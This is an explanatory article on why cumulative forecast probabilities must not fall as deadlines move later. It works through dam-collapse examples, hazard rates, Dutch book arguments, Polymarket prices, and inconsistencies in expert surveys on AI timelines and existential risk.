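# Temporal coherence of forecasts: why cumulative probabilities must not fall as the deadline moves later

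## Why a later deadline cannot have a lower probability

Temporal coherence requires that a forecaster not give an event a lower probability when the deadline is later. For example, the probability that an event will happen by 2050 must be at least as high as the probability that it will happen by 2040. These probabilities are cumulative, meaning that each covers the whole time from the forecast to its deadline, called the horizon. A forecast for 2050 therefore counts an event in 2031 as fully as one in 2049. Long-range questions about wars, disasters and new technologies often take this form because hardly anyone can predict the year of such an event, but whether it comes within ten years or fifty may matter a great deal. Both people and AI systems violate temporal coherence, even though the requirement seems obvious.

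Suppose an engineer inspects an ageing dam and gives a 10% probability that it will collapse by 2030, 30% by 2040 and 45% by 2050, where "by" a year means by the end of that year.

### The proof from nested events

A dam that collapses in 2036 has collapsed by 2040, and it has also collapsed by 2050. The same goes for any other date up to the end of 2040: every way of meeting the earlier deadline also meets the later one. The converse fails, because the dam might stand through 2040 and give way in 2044. The event "collapse by 2050" therefore has two parts that cannot both happen, and its probability is their sum:

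P(by 2050) = P(by 2040) + P(first happens in 2041–2050)

With the engineer's numbers, 45% = 30% + 15%. The last term is a probability, so it cannot be negative, and the sum cannot be smaller than P(by 2040). The proof needs only two standard axioms of probability: probabilities are never negative, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that probabilities may never decrease along a chain of events in which each implies the next. In the paper's example, an election candidate cannot be more likely to win by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%. Deadlines form such a chain, with the earliest date as the narrowest event. A pair of forecasts violates the rule if the later deadline has the lower probability.

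A later deadline can have the same probability as an earlier one. If the engineer had given 30% for both the 2040 and 2050 deadlines, the term for 2041–2050 would be zero. These forecasts would be coherent, but they would commit the engineer to the strong claim that a dam still standing at the end of 2040 has no chance of collapsing in the following ten years.

### The distribution function and the hazard

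The three forecasts are points on a single curve. Let T be the date of the collapse, with T infinite if the dam never collapses. The cumulative distribution function F(t) is the probability that T is on or before date t, so F(2040) = 0.30. Temporal coherence means that F never decreases as t moves later. F need not reach 100%, since there may be some probability that the dam never collapses.

People who feel that a later date should get a lower probability often reasonably expect the danger to shrink. That expectation is about the hazard, which is the probability that the event happens in a period given that it has not happened before. The hazard equals the probability that the event first happens in the period divided by the probability that it has not happened when the period begins.

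| Period | Cumulative probability at the end | First happens in the period | Not yet happened at the start | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2030 | 10% | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 2031–2040 | 30% | 20% | 90% | 20/90 = 22% |
| 2041–2050 | 45% | 15% | 70% | 15/70 = 21% |

The engineer thinks the dam is slightly less likely to collapse in the 2040s, if it lasts that long, than in the 2030s, but the cumulative probability still rises from 30% to 45%. Hazards can rise or fall from one period to the next. Any series of hazards between 0 and 100% gives a coherent forecast, because the chance that the dam is still standing is the product of its chances of surviving each period. Here that product is 0.90 × 0.78 × 0.79, or about 0.55, which leaves a 45% chance of collapse by 2050. A forecast of 20% by 2040 and 15% by 2050 would require a hazard for the 2040s of −5/80, or about −6%, which is impossible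 because a probability cannot be negative.

The hazard can fall steeply while the cumulative probability rises, as prices on the prediction market Polymarket show. People there trade contracts that pay a dollar if a stated event happens, so a price of 0.20 corresponds roughly to a probability of 20%. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) describes the market's 63 contracts on whether the United States would strike Iran by various dates in 2026. On February 21, a week before the strike, the contract for February 28 traded at 0.20, the one for March 31 at 0.63 and the one for December 31 at 0.75. Those prices imply a hazard of 0.43/0.80, or 54%, for March and 0.12/0.37, or 32%, for the remaining nine months of the year. Traders thought a strike was most likely in the near term, but they still priced the December contract above the March one.

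Fan and colleagues also use the curve to separate whether the event will happen from when it will happen, which a single deadline combines. The price for the last deadline, 0.75, is the estimated probability of a strike within 2026. Dividing 0.20 by 0.75 gives about 27%, the chance that a strike would come by February 28 if it came that year. For dates between two deadlines, they assume a constant daily hazard. On the same assumption, the engineer's probability of collapse by the end of 2035, which the engineer did not state, would be about 21%.

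### The sure-loss argument

The technical sense of "coherent" comes from an argument about betting. In *La prévision*, Bruno de Finetti (1937) identified a person's degree of belief with the odds at which that person would bet. He called a set of beliefs incoherent if some combination of bets at those odds would make the person lose money whatever happened. Philosophers call such a combination a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey had made the same point in passing in the 1920s.

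On de Finetti's reading, a forecaster who holds 20% by 2040 and 15% by 2050 considers it fair to pay 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the dam collapses by 2040, and to sell for 15 cents a ticket that pays $1 if it collapses by 2050. Both tickets pay as soon as the dam collapses. The dam may collapse by 2040, collapse after 2040 but by 2050, or not collapse by 2050.

| When the dam collapses | 2040 ticket, bought for 20 cents | 2050 ticket, sold for 15 cents | Forecaster's total |
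|---|---|---|---|
| By 2040 | gains 80 cents | loses 85 cents | −5 cents |
| 2041–2050 | loses 20 cents | loses 85 cents | −$1.05 |
| Later or never | loses 20 cents | gains 15 cents | −5 cents |

The forecaster starts 5 cents down, and no outcome wins the money back. If the dam collapses by 2040, they receive a dollar and pay a dollar. If it collapses in the 2040s, they pay a dollar and receive nothing. The smallest loss equals the gap between the two probabilities. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to score a set of inconsistent forecasts by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them.

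The standard objection is that nobody has to bet at the probabilities they state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* collects several versions of it. An incoherent person can refuse the bets, or may never meet anyone clever enough to offer them. Two bets that are each acceptable may also be unacceptable together. For example, a man with four dollars who needs two for his bus fare might risk two dollars on either of two wagers, but not on both. The same ticket prices also make a sure gain possible, because someone who sells the 2040 ticket for 20 cents and buys the 2050 one for 15 gains at least 5 cents in every outcome. This would seem to count in favor of incoherence if exposure to a sure loss were enough to condemn it.

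Delay is also a serious difficulty when deadlines are decades away. According to the encyclopedia, a seller has the money now and pays later, if at all, while a buyer is in the opposite position. Suppose the tickets paid only on their deadlines instead of at the collapse. A coherent forecaster in 2026 who gave 30% by 2040 and 32% by 2050, and who discounted future money at 3% a year, would value the 2040 ticket at about 20 cents and the 2050 ticket at about 16. The price would fall with the later deadline although the probability rose. So the sure-loss argument works only if the tickets pay at the same time when both win, and a price is a probability only to the extent that traders ignore delay and risk.

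Where people bet on short deadlines, a later deadline usually costs at least as much as an earlier one. Fan and colleagues examined 282 sets of Polymarket deadlines on geopolitical events and found that a later deadline was more than two cents cheaper than an earlier one in only 0.6% of 12,573 daily readings. Traders could profit from such a gap, which probably helps keep gaps rare.

None of the objections affects the rule, because the proof from nested events doesn't involve bets. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, Christensen (1996) imagines beings who have beliefs but no preferences, and so no reason to accept or refuse a bet. If one of them thought P more likely than "P or Q", something would still be wrong with its beliefs. Christensen treats the sure loss as a symptom of that defect. "By 2050" has the form "P or Q", where P is "by 2040" and Q is "first in 2041–2050".

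Philosophers have not settled why degrees of belief should obey the probability axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that attempts to free the betting argument from preferences, including Christensen's, have not succeeded. It also argues that a person may reasonably be less than certain of a logical truth that is too hard to see. That second point is hard to extend to deadlines, because anyone who has both questions in view can see without mathematics that 2040 comes before 2050.

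### Pairs of forecasts that the rule does not cover

The rule applies only to cumulative probabilities that one forecaster gives for one event at one time. Many pairs of numbers that seem to violate it don't meet these conditions.

The most common confusion is between "in" and "by". The rule applies only to the probability of a collapse by a given date, which must not fall as the date moves later. The engineer can therefore give a collapse in the 2040s a lower probability (15%) than a collapse in the 2030s (20%). Even if the hazard were the same every year, the probability of a collapse in each successive year would shrink, because the dam would first have to survive all the earlier years.

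Some questions ask about a state that can reverse. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) includes an example, though for a different purpose: "Will over half of the US Senate be women in 2035?" A forecaster could coherently give a higher probability for 2035 than for 2045, because a majority won at one election can be lost at another. The paper's monotonicity check uses quantities that move in only one direction, such as the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest by a given year, which cannot fall, or the men's 100-metre world record, which cannot rise. The rule applies to a reversible state if the question asks whether it will have occurred *at any time* up to the date, because once women have held more than half the seats, it stays true that they have done so.

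Definitions also matter. If the earlier question asks about any collapse by 2040 and the later one asks about a collapse by 2050 that kills someone, the later question may well deserve the lower probability, because a collapse in 2036 that killed no one would count for the first question but not the second. If the later question has the looser definition, the rule still holds. The rule applies when a "yes" to the question with the earlier deadline guarantees a "yes" to the other.

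Conditions can also break the nesting. An engineer might put the chance of collapse at 30% by 2040 if the owner neglects the dam and 12% by 2050 if the owner rebuilds the spillway, and both forecasts could be right. The proof still holds when both forecasts carry the same condition. But forecasters can add a condition without noticing. On the engineer's figures, "the chance of collapse by 2050, given that the dam is still standing at the end of 2040" is 21%. It is lower than the 30% by 2040 because it is a hazard, which covers only the years after 2040, and not a cumulative probability.

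If one engineer gives 30% by 2040 and another gives 20% by 2050, they disagree, but neither is being incoherent. Group averages can show the same pattern. If different people answer the two questions, the average may be lower for the later deadline without anyone having made an error. This can't happen to the group's mean or median if the same people answer both questions and each of them is coherent.

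The last case, forecasts made at different times, is the least intuitive. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) gave their subjects a problem about a tourist who reaches a bus stop at 11:30 at night. There is a 60% chance that the route is still running, and if it is, the bus is equally likely to arrive in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. Each interval therefore starts with a 10% probability, leaving 40% for no bus. After five minutes without a bus, the probability that one will come by midnight is 50 out of the remaining 90 points, or 56%. At 11:45 it is 30 out of 70, or 43%, and at 11:55 it is 10 out of 50, or 20%. The probability falls even though the deadline has not moved and the tourist has reasoned correctly throughout. Over the same period, the chance of a bus in the *next* five minutes rises from 10%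 to 20%.

If the dam is still standing at the end of 2030 and the engineer has learned nothing else, the probability of collapse by 2040 drops from 30% to 20/90, or 22%, and the probability of collapse by 2050 drops from 45% to 35/90, or 39%. The 2050 probability is still higher than the 2040 one. It would be a mistake to compare a 2050 forecast made on one date with a 2040 forecast made on another. New evidence can outweigh the years without a collapse, and an inspection that finds cracks may raise both probabilities.

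In markets, traders with no private information should produce this decline. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), a study of Polymarket contracts with fixed deadlines, calculates the price a rational trader would set from the general hazard alone and compares the actual price with that baseline. The study counts only a move beyond the baseline, toward the eventual outcome, as a possible sign of trading on private information.

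## Forecasts that fall, or barely rise, with a later deadline

Forecasters with good track records also break temporal coherence. Some of the evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute asked 169 people to forecast global catastrophes and related developments, including advances in AI. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments, and 89 were experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons. Participants refined their forecasts in teams and could win prizes for good written arguments. Forecasts for 2100 could not be checked in time to reward accuracy, so the organizers scored long-range forecasts by how well participants predicted one another's answers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability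 forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views.

The forecasts predate most of today's AI systems, and the same people might answer very differently now, but that doesn't affect whether their forecasts were consistent with each other.

### A later deadline with a lower median

Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, compares the tournament's forecasts with a survey that participants filled in between November 2022 and February 2023. They answered it without discussion and without any reward for accuracy. Two of the questions concerned an extraordinary jump in world output: a year in which global GDP, adjusted for inflation, exceeds 115% of its highest level in any earlier full year. The deadline was 2070 in one question and 2100 in the other. These were the median answers:

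| Group | Number of answers | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 78 | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 58 | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts only | 23 | 15% | 5% |

In all three rows the later deadline has the lower probability. The gap is under one percentage point for the superforecasters, but the AI experts' median for 2100 is a third of their median for 2070.

The wordings differ in one respect. The organizers called the event "transformative AI" in the 2070 question and then defined it by the jump in GDP, whereas the 2100 question mentioned only GDP. The label doesn't make the numbers coherent. If respondents took it to mean that AI had to cause the growth, the 2070 event was narrower than the 2100 event, which counts growth from any source, so the 2070 probability should have been even lower.

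The answers could be coherent if respondents misread the question, ignoring its definition of transformative AI and using their own. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, for example, uses the term for software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Someone using that definition could consistently give 15% to transformative AI by 2070 and 5% to the jump in GDP by 2100 if they thought AI might transform society without making the economy grow so fast.

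The label may also have caused a real inconsistency. People often judge a detailed scenario more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the XPT's researchers, discussed this mistake with the online magazine Edge in 2015. An economic boom driven by AI is easy to picture, while a question that mentions only 15% growth may remind people that the world economy usually grows by about 3% a year. This explanation is conjecture because the survey didn't ask the 2070 question without the label.

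### What a reversed pair of medians proves

Hadshar remarks that the forecasters' views "appear inconsistent". The published figures are medians, however, and temporal coherence is a requirement on individuals.

If the same 23 people answer both questions and their median falls from 2070 to 2100, at least one of them must have violated the rule. The median for 2100 is the 12th-lowest answer, so at least 12 people gave that probability or a lower one. If everyone is coherent, those people gave no higher a probability for 2070, so the median for 2070 cannot be higher either. The same argument works for every position in the sorted list, and therefore for groups of any size.

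At least 12 of the 23 AI experts gave 15% or more by 2070, and at least 12 gave 5% or less by 2100. Those two groups add up to 24, so at least one expert was in both and gave the later deadline at most a third of the probability they gave the earlier one.

This assumes that the same people answered both questions, which the matching numbers of answers suggest but don't prove. If different people answered, the reversal doesn't prove incoherence, and the median of a small group is especially sensitive to who answers. In the tournament, only five of the AI experts who later took the survey had given a probability for the jump in GDP by 2100. Their median was 25%, compared with 5% for the 23 in the survey.

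Medians can also hide violations. If three people give 5%, 10% and 20% by 2070 and, in the same order, 20%, 9% and 11% by 2100, the median rises from 10% to 11% even though two of the three people are incoherent. Researchers still have good reason to publish medians. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, taking the median of the XPT's short-range forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. But a median is a poor guide to how many people broke the rule, and Hadshar gives no count.

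One anecdote comes from a participant who later complained in an online comment about low-effort answers, including probabilities that were higher for 2030 than for 2050. The participant also remembered a forecaster who estimated that fewer than 100 humans would ever live in the future, and hoped that the organizers had filtered out such answers but didn't know whether they had.

### Forecasts that conflict without breaking the rule

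Other medians from the tournament rise steeply with the deadline. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The superforecasters' medians were 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100.

In the later survey, the superforecasters' median for AGI by 2070 was 13%, lower than the earlier 20.5% for 2050. This doesn't violate the coherence rule, because the two forecasts are about different events. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as that would. Bostrom might announce that AGI exists while it is still too expensive or too limited to do most jobs. The people and the dates also differ. About 30 superforecasters answered the Bostrom question by the end of October 2022,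 and 78 answered the survey over the following months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The two forecasts are still hard to reconcile. If the hazard is constant between 2050 and 2100, the Bostrom medians imply a probability of about 50% by 2070. Someone who accepted both this and the 13% would have to think it quite likely that by 2070 Bostrom would have declared AGI but cheap substitutes for human workers would not exist.

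Hadshar points out another conflict. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50%, but about 38% agreed with the statement that AGI would arise within 50 years, meaning by the end of 2072. Among the experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. The later date has the higher figure, as temporal coherence requires, but two extra years can hardly explain such a large difference. Perhaps some people "agree" with a statement they consider less than 50% likely.

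### The answers that AI Impacts removed

There is a count of violations for the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run several times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 edition, with 2,778 respondents who had recently published at leading AI venues. For each milestone, such as AI that can fold laundry, a respondent gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. Half gave probabilities for fixed dates, and half gave dates for fixed probabilities.

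The researchers found that 196 people, or 7% of all respondents, gave probabilities that decreased over time. When the dates were fixed, a respondent might give a 40% chance within 10 years and 30% within 20. When the probabilities were fixed, a respondent might say that a milestone had a 10% chance of arriving within 30 years but a 50% chance within 20. Respondents typically faced several of these questions, and one reversed answer was enough to count a person among the 196.

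Grace and colleagues removed the decreasing answers as errors, although researchers can also correct such answers. They then fitted a smooth cumulative curve, which can never fall, to each remaining set of three points and averaged the curves. The published forecasts would therefore have looked coherent no matter how many respondents had given decreasing answers.

Seven of the 196 also gave probabilities for fixed dates that added up to 100%. Cumulative probabilities overlap, so they have no reason to add up to 100%. The sum suggests that these people treated the dates as the ends of separate periods and gave, for example, 50% to the first ten years, 30% to the next ten and 20% to the thirty after that. Some answers of this kind can't be detected by looking for a decrease, because probabilities such as 20%, 30% and 50% rise with the date, as cumulative ones can. Presumably that's why Grace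 and colleagues also removed answers that added up to 100%, though only from people who had given decreasing probabilities somewhere.

The seven may not be the only ones who misread the question. If a respondent gave a separate probability for each period and left a 30% chance that the milestone would come later or never, the answers would add up to 70%. Those answers would look no different from a careless respondent's. Some respondents did answer carelessly, or at least hurriedly, writing a calendar year such as 2033 where the question asked for a number of years.

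Asking about each deadline separately might also cause violations, because a person who considers 2070 on one page and 2100 on another may never compare the two answers. This is a plausible guess about the XPT survey, where the questions also had different wordings, but it can't explain the reversals in ESPAI, where a single question covered all three dates.

### Forecasts that barely rise

Horizon insensitivity means giving nearly the same probability for very different horizons. Such forecasts can be coherent and still implausible.

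During the Syrian civil war, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues asked both ordinary participants in a forecasting tournament and superforecasters how likely Bashar al-Assad's regime was to fall. In each group, they randomly assigned some people a three-month deadline and others a six-month one.

| Group | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 6 months at a constant hazard | Implied hazard for months 4–6 |
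|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% | 11% |

The fourth column assumes that the regime, if it lasted three months, would be just as likely to fall in the next three. At 40% per three months, its chance of lasting six is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so its chance of falling is 64%. The last column gives the hazard that the actual answers imply. Together, the ordinary forecasters' answers mean that the regime had a 40% chance of falling in the first three months but, if it survived them, only a 2% chance of falling in the next three.

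No individual gave both numbers, so nobody was inconsistent. But because Mellers and her colleagues assigned the deadlines at random, the two groups should have held similar views about Syria. Doubling the time apparently made almost no difference to the ordinary forecasters. The Assad question is an extreme example, since they did respond to the deadline in the other cases Mellers tested, though too weakly.

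A constant hazard is only a benchmark. The actual danger to a regime may peak and then pass, for example if rebels are about to attack the capital with their last reserves. The hazard can also fall because the forecaster doesn't know how strong the regime is. Suppose it is equally likely to be brittle, with a 75% chance of falling in any three months, or solid, with a 5% chance. The probability of a fall is then 40% within three months but only 52% within six, because a regime that survives the first three months is probably solid. Lowering the six-month probability to 41% would still take much more extreme assumptions.

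Daniel Kahneman had predicted that most forecasters would ignore the deadline. In earlier research on scope insensitivity, people had given much the same answers whether 2,000 or 200,000 migratory birds were at stake. He attributed this insensitivity to people replacing a hard question with an easier one. When asked for the chance that a regime will fall within a certain time, they weigh the signs that it is weak against the signs that it is strong, and that comparison comes out the same for any deadline.

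The superforecasters did better even though each of them saw only one deadline. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, list sensitivity to scope, including time, among the skills superforecasters acquired in the tournaments. They also note that superforecasters, the most accurate 2% of participants each year, worked in teams that shared more information than others did. We therefore can't tell from the Assad result how much of the advantage came from talent and how much from practice or teamwork.

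### How probabilities grow over decades

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, tested horizons of 5, 10 and 25 years. They asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons. In 1997 they also asked which countries' borders would change and which countries would lose territory to secession. They told the forecasters that cumulative probabilities can never go down over time, and asked them to judge how quickly the risk would rise.

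On average, the probabilities rose by 4 percentage points between 5 and 10 years and by 8 points between 10 and 25 years. These averages are small partly because 65% of the answers were zero. The scale had steps of ten points, and the researchers told people to round very small probabilities down.

Tetlock and colleagues compared the answers with a constant hazard. If f is the probability for one period, the probability for n periods is

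P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Under a constant hazard, a forecaster who gives 20% for five years should give 36% for ten years and 67% for 25. At 1% a year, the probability over a century is 63%. Adding the yearly probabilities would give 100%, and averaging them would give 1%. The forecasters' answers for the longer periods differed from the constant-hazard figures by 8 percentage points on average, and from simple addition by 10. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their probabilities too slowly to match a constant hazard. The experts on nuclear proliferation came closest to matching one, and they were also more accurate than the other forecasters about which countries would declare nuclear weapons.

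In 1997 the researchers also asked about the use of nuclear weapons in combat, with deadlines up to a century away. The table compares the mean answers of the 11 proliferation experts and the 23 other forecasters with a constant hazard calculated from each group's ten-year figure.

| Horizon | Experts | Constant hazard | Others | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
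| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The experts' mean forecasts stay close to what a constant hazard predicts out to 100 years. The non-experts' means start much higher but rise so slowly that the two groups almost agree at 50 and 100 years. Averaging probably explains part of that slow rise, because the non-experts disagreed widely. When people disagree about how likely nuclear war is, their mean forecast rises more slowly than a constant hazard predicts, even if each person's forecasts match a constant hazard exactly.

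Tetlock and colleagues consider two explanations for the slow growth in the answers about nuclear proliferation and borders. Forecasters may have anchored on their five-year answer and adjusted it too little, or the real risk may not have been constant. They favor anchoring and argue that the period from 1997 to 2022 doesn't fit the alternative. Their own outcomes make that less clear, because of the 40 possible border changes and secessions, 4 happened within five years, 5 within ten and 9 within 25. A forecaster who extrapolated the five-year rate of 10% at a constant hazard would have expected about 16 by the end, which is far too many. However, nine events are few, and the total would grow more slowly over time even if each country had a constant risk of its own, because the most fragile borders would tend to change first.

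In the same study, one average falls as the deadline moves later, even though every forecaster may have been consistent. Non-experts gave a mean probability of 46% to the border changes and secessions that had happened by the ten-year deadline, and 41% to those that had happened by the 25-year deadline. The second average covers nine events instead of five, and forecasters had thought the four additional ones less likely.

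Nearly equal probabilities can also be reasonable. In the 2023 ESPAI, some respondents gave the probability that advances in AI would ever cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and others gave the probability that this would happen within 100 years. The median was 5% in both groups, and the means were 16.2% and 14.4%. The survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, so a respondent could sensibly think that if AI is going to cause such a disaster, it will probably do so within a century. The second group might instead have ignored the time limit, as the forecasters did with Assad.

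## Asking for a probability by a year, or for the year that matches a probability

The engineer in the dam example gave a 30% chance of collapse by 2040. If a colleague had instead asked for the year by which the chance of collapse reaches 30%, a coherent engineer would have answered 2040. Both answers give a point on the cumulative curve F. The questioner either chooses a date t and gets the probability F(t), or chooses a probability and gets the first date at which F reaches it. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls the first kind of question the "fixed-years framing" and the second the "fixed-probabilities framing".

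Answers to the two kinds of question must be consistent with each other. An engineer who gives an event a 45% chance by 2050 can't also name 2045 as the year when the chance reaches 50%, because the later date would then have the lower probability. The AI researchers' answers in ESPAI were inconsistent.

### The gap in the surveys

In 2023 the organizers randomly assigned half the respondents to each framing. One half estimated the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Respondents kept the same framing for the whole survey, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* says was meant to reduce confusion.

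The main milestone was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The last horizon for HLMI was 40 years instead of 50. Grace and colleagues say this began as a mistake in an earlier edition, and that they kept it so the surveys would stay consistent.

The 875 people who answered in years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, once the researchers had turned their answers into a curve. For the 837 who answered in probabilities, the figure was 34 years. The gap was already there in the raw answers. The table gives the median answers for 2016, from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), and for 2023, from Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

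| Question about HLMI | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 5 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 20 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 50 |
| Probability within 10 years | 1% | 10% |
| Probability within 20 years | 10% | 30% |
| Probability within 40 years | 30% | 50% |

In 2016, the half of respondents who answered in years put an even chance of HLMI 40 years away, while the half who answered in probabilities gave it only a 30% chance within 40 years. In 2023, the same conflict appeared at 20 years. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports that an even chance was 29 years away for those who answered in years and 46 years away for those who answered in probabilities. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the results were not yet available when it wrote the FAQ.

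AI Impacts saw the effect while preparing the first survey, when it tried questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Most of the questions showed the same pattern, but AI Impacts (2017) describes the evidence as "modest". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) also reports a fairly modest effect. In its regression, which adjusted for each respondent's gender, citations, seniority and region, the fixed-probabilities framing brought the 50% date for HLMI forward by about 29% (p = 0.04). Where respondents had studied made a much larger difference, as those with North American degrees gave dates nearly three times as far away as those with Asian degrees.

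The effect is also less regular for narrower milestones. Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* disputes that it is consistent, because fixed years gave later forecasts in only five of ten sampled tasks. The 2016 medians for all 32 narrow tasks suggest that the gap is mostly at high probabilities. For 15 tasks, the half of respondents who answered in years put a 50% chance exactly ten years away. The median probability that the other half gave for ten years was below 50% for seven of these tasks, exactly 50% for five and above 50% for three. For 16 tasks, the first half put a 90% chance 10, 20 or 50 years away, so those answers can be compared too. The other half gave less than 90% by that date for 14 of them. For example, the first half put a 90% chance on AI folding laundry as well as a shop employee within ten years, and the other half gave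 it 55%.

### Who is being inconsistent

Each respondent saw only one framing, so none of them was necessarily incoherent. The violation appears when the two halves' answers are treated as one forecaster's. That forecaster would give HLMI a 50% chance by year 17 but less than 50% by year 20, because the fixed-years curve doesn't reach 50% until year 34.

As with the Assad forecasts, though, random assignment means the two halves should have held similar views, and with more than 800 people in each, chance can hardly explain such a large difference. The medians show the difference without any curve. At least half of those who answered in years said HLMI would reach a 50% chance within 20 years. If the framing made no difference, about half of the others should have given it at least 50% by year 20, but at least half of them gave 30% or less. For the job of retail salesperson, about 85% of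 one group gave automation at least an even chance within 20 years, compared with about half of the other.

Many respondents would therefore probably have contradicted themselves if asked both questions on separate occasions. ESPAI didn't test this, and people who saw the questions side by side might have reconciled their answers. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on these dates "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree.

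The same survey shows a still larger gap between forecasts for two descriptions of automation. The combined 2023 forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but a 50% chance of "full automation of labor" only by 2116. Full automation means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. It should come no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. In 2016 the median probabilities within 20 years were 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts differ this way. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the people asked about full automation had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Some may also have thought that full automation required employers to adopt the machines,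 although the question said otherwise. Asking for years rather than probabilities can hardly explain the gap, because in 2023 both framings of the full-automation question gave medians that fit one rising curve: 2% by year 20, 10% at both year 40 and year 50, and 50% at year 70.

### How three answers become a curve

To combine the framings, the researchers first fit a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. Its cumulative curve is

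F(t) = (1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)) ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

where t is the number of years from the survey and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. The number θ stretches the curve along the time axis, and k sets its shape. If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is larger, the hazard rises with time, and if k is smaller, it falls. For each respondent, the researchers choose the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the three stated probabilities and the curve. They then average everyone's curves year by year, giving the two framings equal weight.

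The combined curve never falls. The expression inside the integral is never negative, so no person's curve falls, and neither does their average. Averaging also removes the conflict between the two halves. The combined curve for 2023 reaches 50% after 24 years, where the fixed-probabilities curve is above 50% and the fixed-years curve is below it.

Fitting a gamma curve also means assuming that every milestone will happen eventually, because the curve always approaches 100%. Someone who gives HLMI a 5%, 10% and 15% chance of arriving within 10, 20 and 40 years may think it will probably never exist, but the curve fitted to their answers still makes it certain in the long run. Respondents who answered in years could write "never", which the researchers replaced with 100 million years.

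A curve with only two adjustable numbers generally can't pass through three points either. Adamczewski found that when the fit is poor, it tends to match two answers well and miss the third. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Such errors can survive the fitting because it penalizes a difference of five percentage points equally near 50% and near 100%, where the same difference is a much larger change in the odds. Adamczewski proposes using more flexible curves that pass through all three answers, or keeping the gamma distribution but fitting it with a logarithmic penalty, which is more sensitive to errors near 0% and 100%. Both changes improve individual curves but barely change the average.

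Taking the median of the individual curves instead of their mean makes more difference, lowering the probabilities for early dates and raising them for later ones. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very little confidence that it's an improvement. He also merges the forecasts for HLMI and full automation, arguing that a single figure will circulate anyway. Of seven articles that cited either forecast, six gave only the one for HLMI. The merged forecast is 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. It is coherent, but it hides how much the answers differed between the two descriptions and between the framings, though Adamczewski recommends showing the range of the middle half of responses beside it.

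### Possible causes of the gap

The gap also appears in the raw 2023 medians, so curve fitting didn't create it. The probability of HLMI reaches 50% after 20 years in one framing and 40 in the other, the same ratio as the fitted 17 and 34.

The wording of the fixed-years question probably matters little. In the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire, that question asks how likely it is that HLMI exists "in 10 years", which could mean at that moment rather than at any time before it. But HLMI is unlikely to disappear once it exists, especially as respondents were asked to assume no major disruption to science. The questions about narrow tasks avoided the ambiguity by asking what would be feasible "within the next" 10 years, and many of them still showed a gap between the two ways of asking.

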